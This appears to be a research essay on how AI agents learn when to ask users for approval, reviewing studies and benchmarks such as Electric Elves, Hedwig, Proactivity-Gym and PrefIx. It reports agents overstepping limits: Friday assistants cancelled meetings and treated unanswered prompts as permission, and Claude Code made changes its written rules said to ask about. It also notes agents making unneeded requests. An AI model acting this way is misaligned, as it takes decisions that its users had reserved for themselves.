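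These results are less relevant to personal check-in policies than the list of preferences suggests. The agent was rewarded for following a stated preference, so it didn't have to discover one. Sun and colleagues held back eight preferences to test whether the training carried over to new ones, but all eight concerned the form of a question, such as writing it in Italian or including a joke. The score for following preferences also counted only sessions in which the agent asked something, so for users who wanted no questions, it left out every session in which the agent did what they wanted. If the 100% figure covers all the simulated users, the agent asked even these users something in every session with a vague bug report.

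Sun and colleagues then had 33 people with programming experience use the trained agent and two others. The trained agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the others, and participants judged the number of questions about right in 79% of cases. Some still complained that there were too many questions or that they were too general. The questions were meant to clarify poorly described bugs, and people may welcome such questions more than requests to approve commands.

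### How many approvals are enough?

An agent that learns from approvals needs a rule for how many are enough to stop asking. Suppose it has asked about one kind of action *n* times and the user has approved every time. If the chance of an objection is *p*, the probability of *n* approvals in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound on the objection rate of roughly 3/*n*. Once this bound is below the user's asking threshold, the agent can stop asking with reasonable confidence.

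| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking threshold | 0.9% | 50% |
| Approvals needed, with no refusals | about 320 | 5 |
| Time the user spends answering | about 160 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Decisions needed if one is a refusal | about 510 | 8 |

The agent can adapt to B within a day but may take months to adapt to A. Learning about cautious users takes longest because an agent needs more evidence to rule out a small risk than a large one. After a single refusal from A, the agent needs nearly 200 more decisions, and refusals are likely even for actions that A should let through. If A objects to 0.2% of some kind of action, as with the 70 safest in the earlier example, A has an almost even chance of refusing at least one of 320 requests.

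This calculation assumes that users refuse everything they don't want. If they catch only a share *r* of unwanted actions, the refusal rate is *rp* instead of *p*, and the agent needs roughly 3*L*/*c* approvals, or about 360 for A and 11 for B. This number depends on how much worse a mistake is than a check-in, but not on the catch rate, because missed mistakes weaken approvals as evidence and reduce the value of asking by the same proportion.

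An agent also can't learn about rare, serious harms this way. B's threshold for deleting the backups was about 0.4%, so the agent would need around 720 approvals before it could stop asking, and no user deletes their backups that many times.

An agent could reach 320 approvals sooner by pooling different kinds of action, but it would then learn little about any one kind from the total. If A has approved 310 file reads and 10 deletions, A's objection rate for deletions alone could still be as high as 26%. Shukla and colleagues give the example of Hedwig becoming less likely to ask about a minor file after the user approves five changes to it. By themselves, five approvals only rule out an objection rate above 45%. Hedwig therefore relies heavily on its starting weights and on what it has learned from other files, which is sensible if the files are alike.

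Data from similar users can shorten the wait in the same way. If people like A have approved some kind of action thousands of times, the agent can start with a low estimate of *p*. But their approvals are evidence about A only to the extent that A resembles them, and the permissions study suggests that this resemblance is hardest to establish for sensitive requests. Their approvals also don't reveal A's threshold, which depends on how bad a mistake would be for A, so the agent is better off asking A about that.

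### How learned rules go wrong

The Electric Elves, a team of software assistants at the University of Southern California, were an early example of agents in daily use that learned rules for when to ask their users. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes how ten members of a research group used them in the second half of 2000. Each person had an assistant called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a talk.

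In the first version, Friday recorded about a dozen facts whenever it faced a decision, then asked what its user wanted done and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. It learned two decision trees (branching sets of yes-or-no rules) from these answers. One determined the action, and the other determined whether to ask first. Unlike many current permission prompts, Friday thus kept approval of an action separate from permission to stop asking.

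Early tests went well. But when Friday asked and the user didn't answer, it waited indefinitely while colleagues sat in a meeting room. The researchers gave users five minutes to respond, after which Friday acted alone, and this led to new failures:

- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
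- A third postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- The director's meeting was Tambe's, and his Friday also volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give, after both a time-out and a hasty generalisation.

When the user didn't respond before the time-out, Friday acted as if it had permission, even though its own rules had left the decision to the user. The sample-size calculation would predict the hasty generalisations, because a handful of examples can't establish that an unusual meeting is safe to cancel. Scerri and colleagues thought the trees might eventually have learned the exceptions, but only from a very large amount of data.

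Modern predictors can make the same mistake. One participant in the permissions study readily shared data for smart-home devices, travel and health but tended to refuse for social life, finance and shopping. The model predicted this person's decisions correctly only 49% of the time. The researchers suspect that it applied habits from one group of topics to the other. Users can also act out of habit. Someone who has approved fifty harmless commands may click "approve" on a risky fifty-first without considering it, and the agent then records the approval.

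When users approve requests without reading them, an agent can become too confident that they want its actions. Suppose A objects to 3% of some kind of action. While A catches 90% of the unwanted ones, A refuses 2.7% of requests and the agent keeps asking. If approval fatigue lowers the catch rate to the 13.6% that Anthropic measured among its testers, the refusal rate falls to 0.4%. An agent that treated this as A's objection rate would conclude that it was below A's threshold and stop asking. Stopping may be right, since requests that A doesn't read do little good, but the agent would have wrongly learned that A is content with these actions.

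Hedwig could also make this error with an attentive user. If a developer approves at least 90% of requests, Hedwig infers that they prefer fewer check-ins and drops the approval step for low-risk plans. User A, who would approve about nine in ten requests, and Maria, who has never refused a ride, could both meet this condition and still want every check-in.

A user's approvals gradually correct an agent that asks too often, but an agent that acts without asking gets no refusals to learn from. Suppose B's agent learns that B doesn't mind edits to a shared document, so it stops asking about them. If B then starts using the document with an important client, B might object to 60% of edits instead of 1%, but the agent's record of approvals would stay the same. B may eventually complain or undo a change. Hedwig can learn from that, but an agent that relied only on approvals could not.

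### Correcting what the agent has learned

One remedy for missing answers is to keep asking occasionally. Suppose A's agent still asks about one in 20 actions of a kind it believes to be safe, chosen at random. This takes A 1.5 seconds per action on average. If A's objection rate rises to 20%, the agent can expect its first refusal after about 110 actions, and A would object to roughly 22 of those. If the rate rises only to 1%, which is still above A's threshold, the first refusal will take more than 2,000 actions. Test questions are therefore useful for detecting large changes in what a user wants, but not small ones. The agent should also explain why it is asking, since a user who has turned off a kind of request may think its return is a fault.

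Another remedy is decay, which gives older decisions less weight. This helps when preferences change, but it limits the effective sample size, and cautious users require large samples. If each decision counts 1% less than the one after it, even an endless record counts as only about 100 decisions, and the upper bound on the objection rate never falls below about 3%. B's agent would still work well, but A's would always have to ask about everything. Discounting old approvals after a particular event, such as a new job, a new project or a new version of the AI model, may work better than steady decay. Shukla and colleagues leave recency weighting to future work.

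Neither remedy helps with rare actions that have serious consequences, so the agent has to treat risk separately from its record of approvals. Scerri and colleagues replaced the decision trees with a planner that weighed the harm of interrupting the user, deciding wrongly and keeping other people waiting. For example, it could ask the user, then postpone the meeting to give them more time, then decide alone. It also gave a fourth postponement an infinite penalty, which ruled out a repeat of the 50 delays. Over seven months the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and the assistants usually made at least half of those changes without asking. The designers set the penalties, so the planner avoided the trees' worst errors largely by relying less on what each Friday had learned.

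Users could then add their own constraints. Some users prohibited Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime, and others required it to ask when they knew they would answer. Scerri and colleagues point out that learning such constraints from experience might take arbitrarily many interactions, while a user can state them in a moment. The planner treated these constraints as absolute and avoided any step that might force it to break one later.

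Hedwig similarly lets developers inspect the preferences it has inferred and revoke any of them without affecting the others. For example, if a developer revokes permission for changes to a project's public interface, Hedwig goes back to checking in for every such change, no matter how many the developer has already approved. This lets the user correct the agent when it has stopped asking and can't discover its mistake.

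Inspection works only if people can understand what they see. Hedwig can also display its learned weights, and an increase in a weight is supposed to make it more likely to go ahead without asking. But when Shukla and colleagues trained it on a simulated cautious developer who refuses risky kinds of change, the weight on risky changes rose by 0.24, and with a simulated permissive developer it fell by 0.33. Both changes are the opposite of what one would expect. Overlap between features might explain this, since the weight on earlier refusals also changed, or the signs may be reversed. A developer couldn't tell which from the numbers. A sentence such as "I no longer ask before changing the public interface" would be much easier to check and, if necessary, revoke.

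## How can one tell whether an agent fits its user?

An agent may have learned from a user's settings, answers and approvals and still check in at the wrong moments. The approval rate won't show this, because user A and Maria approve nearly everything and still want to be asked. A test has to separately count the check-ins the user wanted but didn't get and the unwanted ones.

### Counting mistakes for each user

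Recall and precision are standard measures of these mistakes. Recall is the share of wanted check-ins that the agent made, and precision is the share of the agent's check-ins that the user wanted. An agent that asks about everything has perfect recall, so recall means little without precision. The test also has to measure task success, because an agent could avoid both mistakes by attempting very little.

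All three figures have to be reported for each user. Suppose that 90 users in a hundred are like B and ten are like A, and that each of them has the same 100 actions as before:

| Policy | A: missed | A: unneeded | B: missed | B: unneeded | Decisions that match the user's wishes, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's policy | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 97.2% |
| Ask at 20% and above | 20 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 90.8% |
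| A's policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 | 74.8% |

B's policy looks excellent on average, but it gives users like A only two of the 30 check-ins they want. Averaging each user's recall still gives 91%, but recall for the worst-served tenth of users is 7%, which reveals the problem.

In real data, chance will make some users look badly served, especially if each wanted only a few check-ins. Researchers can correct for this by using half of each user's data to identify the worst-served tenth of users and the other half to measure how well the agent served them.

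### Hedwig and two invented developers

To evaluate Hedwig, their coding agent that learns from a developer's decisions, Shukla and colleagues first gave it 20 artificial decisions, replayed three times, from one of two personas. The cautious persona refused every change to a program's public interface, data model or configuration, while the permissive one approved 19 of its 20 changes. Hedwig then did two small programming tasks that involved 11 write operations.

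A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, read each persona's rules and judged which operations called for a check-in. It chose four for the cautious persona and none for the permissive one. For comparison, Claude Code did the same tasks both with the persona's rules in its CLAUDE.md file and without any rules. The counts leave out its built-in permission prompts, which don't depend on the persona.

| | Cautious: needed check-ins made | Cautious: unneeded | Permissive: unneeded | Decisions that match the judge's, both personas |
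|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedwig | 4 of 4 | 2 | 4 | 16 of 22 |
| Claude Code, written rules | 2 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 20 of 22 |
| Claude Code, no rules | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 18 of 22 |

In the last column, calculated from the published counts, Hedwig ranks below an agent that never checked in. Yet Hedwig was the only agent that gave the cautious persona every check-in it needed. Shukla and colleagues prefer Hedwig's mistakes because an unreviewed change can do real damage, while an extra check-in takes about two seconds. But if each check-in takes five minutes, as it does for user B, Hedwig's four unneeded ones would add 20 minutes to two small tasks.

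Hedwig also adapted less than its perfect recall suggests. It checked in six times for one persona and four times for the other, with a single run for each. This is partly by design, because Hedwig keeps asking about some structural changes even when the developer has approved nearly everything. The comparison with Claude Code was also slightly uneven, because only Hedwig started with a history. Still, Claude Code made two changes that its written rules explicitly required it to ask about, and it should not have needed to learn more about the user to get those right.

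### Several days with three personas

Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, built a much larger test, Proactivity-Gym. Each of its ten scenarios covers seven to ten simulated days of work or everyday life and has three personas. In a scenario about buying a computer monitor, the Reviewer wants to approve both the saved purchase plan and the order, the Planner wants to approve only the order, and the Operator doesn't want to approve either. All three want to approve any refund claim, so an agent can't succeed by assuming the Operator never wants to be asked.

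For each task, the agent can prepare material without presenting it, suggest something for the user to approve, or carry out the task. The researchers call this choice intervention depth. They score how often the agent's choice matches what the persona would want, given the task and any approvals so far.

Oh and colleagues tested 23 combinations of nine models and three harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. Claude Opus 5 matched the user's preferred depth in 52.4% of cases, and the averages for the other models ranged from 39% to 51%. Choosing at random among the three depths would match at most a third of the time, so the agents beat chance. But an agent that always made suggestions might also beat chance without knowing anything about the user. Its score would be a better baseline for judging how much of the 52.4% reflects a fit with the individual.

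A single match rate also does not show in which direction the agents erred. They were a better fit for personas who wanted to review work than for those who wanted to delegate it. When a persona had delegated an action, the agents made no valid attempt at it in 77% of cases, and even Claude Opus 5 made none in 46%. Some of these failures were probably unneeded requests for approval, but the figure would also include cases where an agent never noticed the task.

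Agents that did better work didn't always fit their users better. When Claude Opus 5 ran in a harness called OpenClaw instead of Claude Code, its task score rose from 62.7 to 67.4 out of 100, but its match rate fell from 54.3% to 50.5%. The main tests ran with the models' reasoning turned off. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the most reasoning raised its task score from 50.0 to 58.9, but its match rate rose only from about 51% to 54%.

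Two other models rated how much the user would trust each agent, and they gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 4.25 out of 5. Across all runs, these ratings correlated at 0.70 with task performance but only 0.23 with matching the user's preferred depth. The two models agreed closely (0.89), so adding a third like them would probably not have exposed the problem. A company that relied on such ratings could conclude that users were content with an agent that went against their wishes about half the time.

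### How people rated the same kind of mistake

Oh and colleagues also showed 14 scenarios, most of them adapted from Proactivity-Gym, to 30 people who knew language models well. In some comparisons, two agents did equally good work, but only one respected the user's stated preference about asking. Participants chose that agent 88.3% of the time.

Participants were less consistent when the agent that followed the user's preference left something out and the other agent did complete work. They chose the agent that followed the preference in 68.3% of comparisons when the user had required approval, but in only 15.0% when the user had delegated the task. This makes sense, since approving complete work takes a moment, while an unapproved action may be impossible to undo. A score that counts missed and unneeded check-ins equally therefore doesn't reflect how these participants weighed them. The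 omissions were small, though, such as one missing translation in a set of language notes, and a more serious omission might have changed the 68.3% result.

Participants also read four week-long logs and rated their trust in the agent three times on a five-point scale. The agent's work was always correct. When it violated the user's preference after respecting it, trust fell by 1.86 points on average. When it went back to respecting the preference, trust rose by only 1.27. In the log with a single violation in the middle, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though participants rated the agent's last decision about whether to ask as highly appropriate (4.71).

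Unneeded requests for confirmation also damaged trust. One participant wrote of an agent that had permission to act, "I stopped trusting it after it asked the user again twice".

The experiment asked participants to judge agents from the position of a described user, so they could set aside their own tastes. They chose the agent that respected the user's preference in 85.7% of comparisons when they shared that preference and 90.6% when they didn't. People may therefore be good judges of whether an agent has fitted someone else. They might react differently to the same agent in their own work, because in the experiment they read about a whole week in less than an hour and had no calendar or money at stake.

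The user in these logs had also stated the preference, in one case on the first day and again on the third. The agent was ignoring an instruction, which people may resent more than a wrong guess about a preference they never mentioned. The fall of 1.86 points is therefore a poor estimate of the fall to expect when an agent misjudges an unstated preference.

### Preferences the user never states

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PrefIx*, test whether an agent can work out such a preference. Their benchmark has 31 settings for 14 aspects of interaction, including these:

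| Aspect | Possible preferences |
|---|---|
| Confirmation | For every action; once for a related group; never |
| Clarifying questions | All at once; one at a time |
| Initiative | Act within the task unprompted; wait for a go-ahead |
| Retrying after an error | Retry silently; report the error and ask first |

A language model plays a user with one of these preferences. It is not allowed to state the preference but shows it in conversation, for instance by becoming impatient when the agent asks for confirmation. The benchmark records a confirmation request as an action, just like opening a file, so the researchers can compare the agent's actions with the sequence that would suit the user.

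PrefIx measures task success by the share of the correct actions that the agent took. Model judges then rate seven aspects of the user's experience, such as timing and mental effort, and separately rate how well the agent fitted the user's preference.

Li and colleagues tested four models with only general instructions and with a sample of the user's earlier conversations, from which the model had to infer the user's preference. Seeing the earlier conversations raised the average experience rating by 7.6% and the rating for fit by 18.5%, from 3.28 to 3.88 out of 5. The improvement in fit ranged from 4.1% for Kimi K2 to 32.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. All four models also took more of the correct actions.

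These gains may not come entirely from understanding the user. Both sets of instructions told the model to avoid unnecessary interruptions, but only those for the history condition also encouraged it to take several actions in one turn and said that excessive interaction would be penalised. Those additions could improve the ratings even if the history were useless. A stricter control would give the model the same instructions with the history of a user who had the opposite preference. If the gain remained, it would have little to do with how well the agent fits its user.

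The model judges in PrefIx seem more useful than those in Proactivity-Gym. Five volunteers rated 20 of the interactions, and their average ratings of fit correlated at 0.75 with the models' ratings. One likely reason is that the PrefIx judges knew which actions would suit the user and rated fit directly, whereas the Proactivity-Gym judges rated trust. Individual PrefIx judges were still unreliable, and only the average of all four was reasonably consistent. Each preference also had only about nine test cases, too few to establish how well a model serves, for example, users who never want to confirm anything.

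### What simulated users can show

All three tests use simulated users because a simulated user can repeat a week of work 90 times. The researchers also wrote down the user's preference themselves, so they can count every mistake.

The same feature makes the test easier than real use. A persona's preference is fixed or changes by fixed rules, while real users change their minds, get tired and contradict themselves. In Proactivity-Gym, a language model writes the user's replies, but fixed rules decide whether to approve each request, so the simulated user never approves a purchase out of tiredness or convenience. Hedwig's personas also refuse what they dislike, so Hedwig never had to learn from careless approvals, which could lead it to stop asking for confirmation.

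Simulated users also differ from people in more general ways. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played airline and shop customers in 165 tasks. The simulated customers were more like one another and more cooperative, gave complete information early and seldom pushed back when the agent made a mistake. This made the tasks easier, and agents succeeded more often than with people. On an index of resemblance from 0 to 100, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

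The finding that simulated users are too alike matters most here, because a test population with little variety can leave out the users whom a policy serves badly. The index may not detect this, because its measures of behaviour compare simulators with people as a group. A simulator could therefore match the average person well without reproducing the differences between individuals.

Simulated users can also match some groups of people less closely than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found the worst match for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. An agent's success rate also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user, so a difference of a few points between two agents could disappear or reverse with another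 simulator.

The closest test of a decision like approving an action is *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026). Wang and Hu gave language models a choice that people had faced in an earlier experiment, where they read the beginning of an AI's answer and either relied on it or looked the matter up. The most accurate model's reliance rates differed from people's by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its estimates of how reliance differed between subjects, such as mathematics and law, were off by 8.3 points, whereas assuming no difference would have been off by only 4.6.

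These were older models that anyone can download, and newer ones may do better. But Zhou and Sun's team found that, outside one model family, more generally capable models weren't reliably better at simulating users. For now, simulated users aren't a reliable way to estimate how many people would accept a check-in policy or how much an interruption would bother them.

Simulated users are more useful for finding failures. If an agent ignores a clear written preference from a patient and consistent simulated user, it has a fault that needs fixing before anyone relies on it. Success is weaker evidence, because a real user will be harder to read. Researchers could make the test harder by having simulated users change their minds or approve some requests unread. That would show how much inconsistency and inattention an agent can handle, but researchers would still need data from people to know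 how much to expect.

### An experiment with people's own work

A field experiment could answer more of this question. Several hundred people would use an agent for their own work for about three months. Each week, the software would randomly assign each person a low or high frequency of check-ins for actions that are easy to undo, with everyone experiencing both frequencies several times. Actions that are irreversible or affect other people would keep the same protection throughout.

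Repetition would separate a lasting difference between people from an unusual week. Suppose the effect of more check-ins on time lost varies between people with a standard deviation of 20 minutes a week, and each person's weekly total varies by chance with a standard deviation of 30 minutes. If each person spent one week at each frequency, only 18% of the variance in the measured effects would reflect real differences between people (400 out of 400 + 1,800). With six weeks at each, the share would be 57% (400 out of 400 + 300), though the estimate for any one person would still be rough.

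Satisfaction alone would be a poor measure of fit, since Yan's participants felt in control under every design, including the one that protected them least. The researchers would also record the time people spent answering and getting back to work, whether the task succeeded, and which actions they later reversed. To count missed check-ins, the software could occasionally show someone an action it had taken alone and ask whether they would have wanted to see it first. With participants' consent, it could add a few requests to approve unwanted actions, which would do nothing if approved, to measure how many each person catches.

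If trust recovers as slowly as it did in the study by Oh and colleagues, a bad experience in a week with few check-ins could affect the next week too. The analysis could leave out the first days after each change in frequency, and the random order would keep such effects from always favouring the same frequency. The analysis has to include people who quit or override the assigned frequency, because they may be the ones who disliked it most.

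In a final stage, the researchers would fit a policy to each person and randomly assign everyone to their own fitted policy, the best common one, or a policy fitted to someone else. Comparing the first two groups would show whether fitting is worth the effort. If people did as well with someone else's policy as with their own, any benefit would have to come from something other than fit, such as a better general rule. Along with averages, the results should include how many people each policy left worse off, and by how much.

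Such an experiment could reveal little about rare disasters such as deleted databases, because even several hundred people working for three months would probably not have enough of them to compare.
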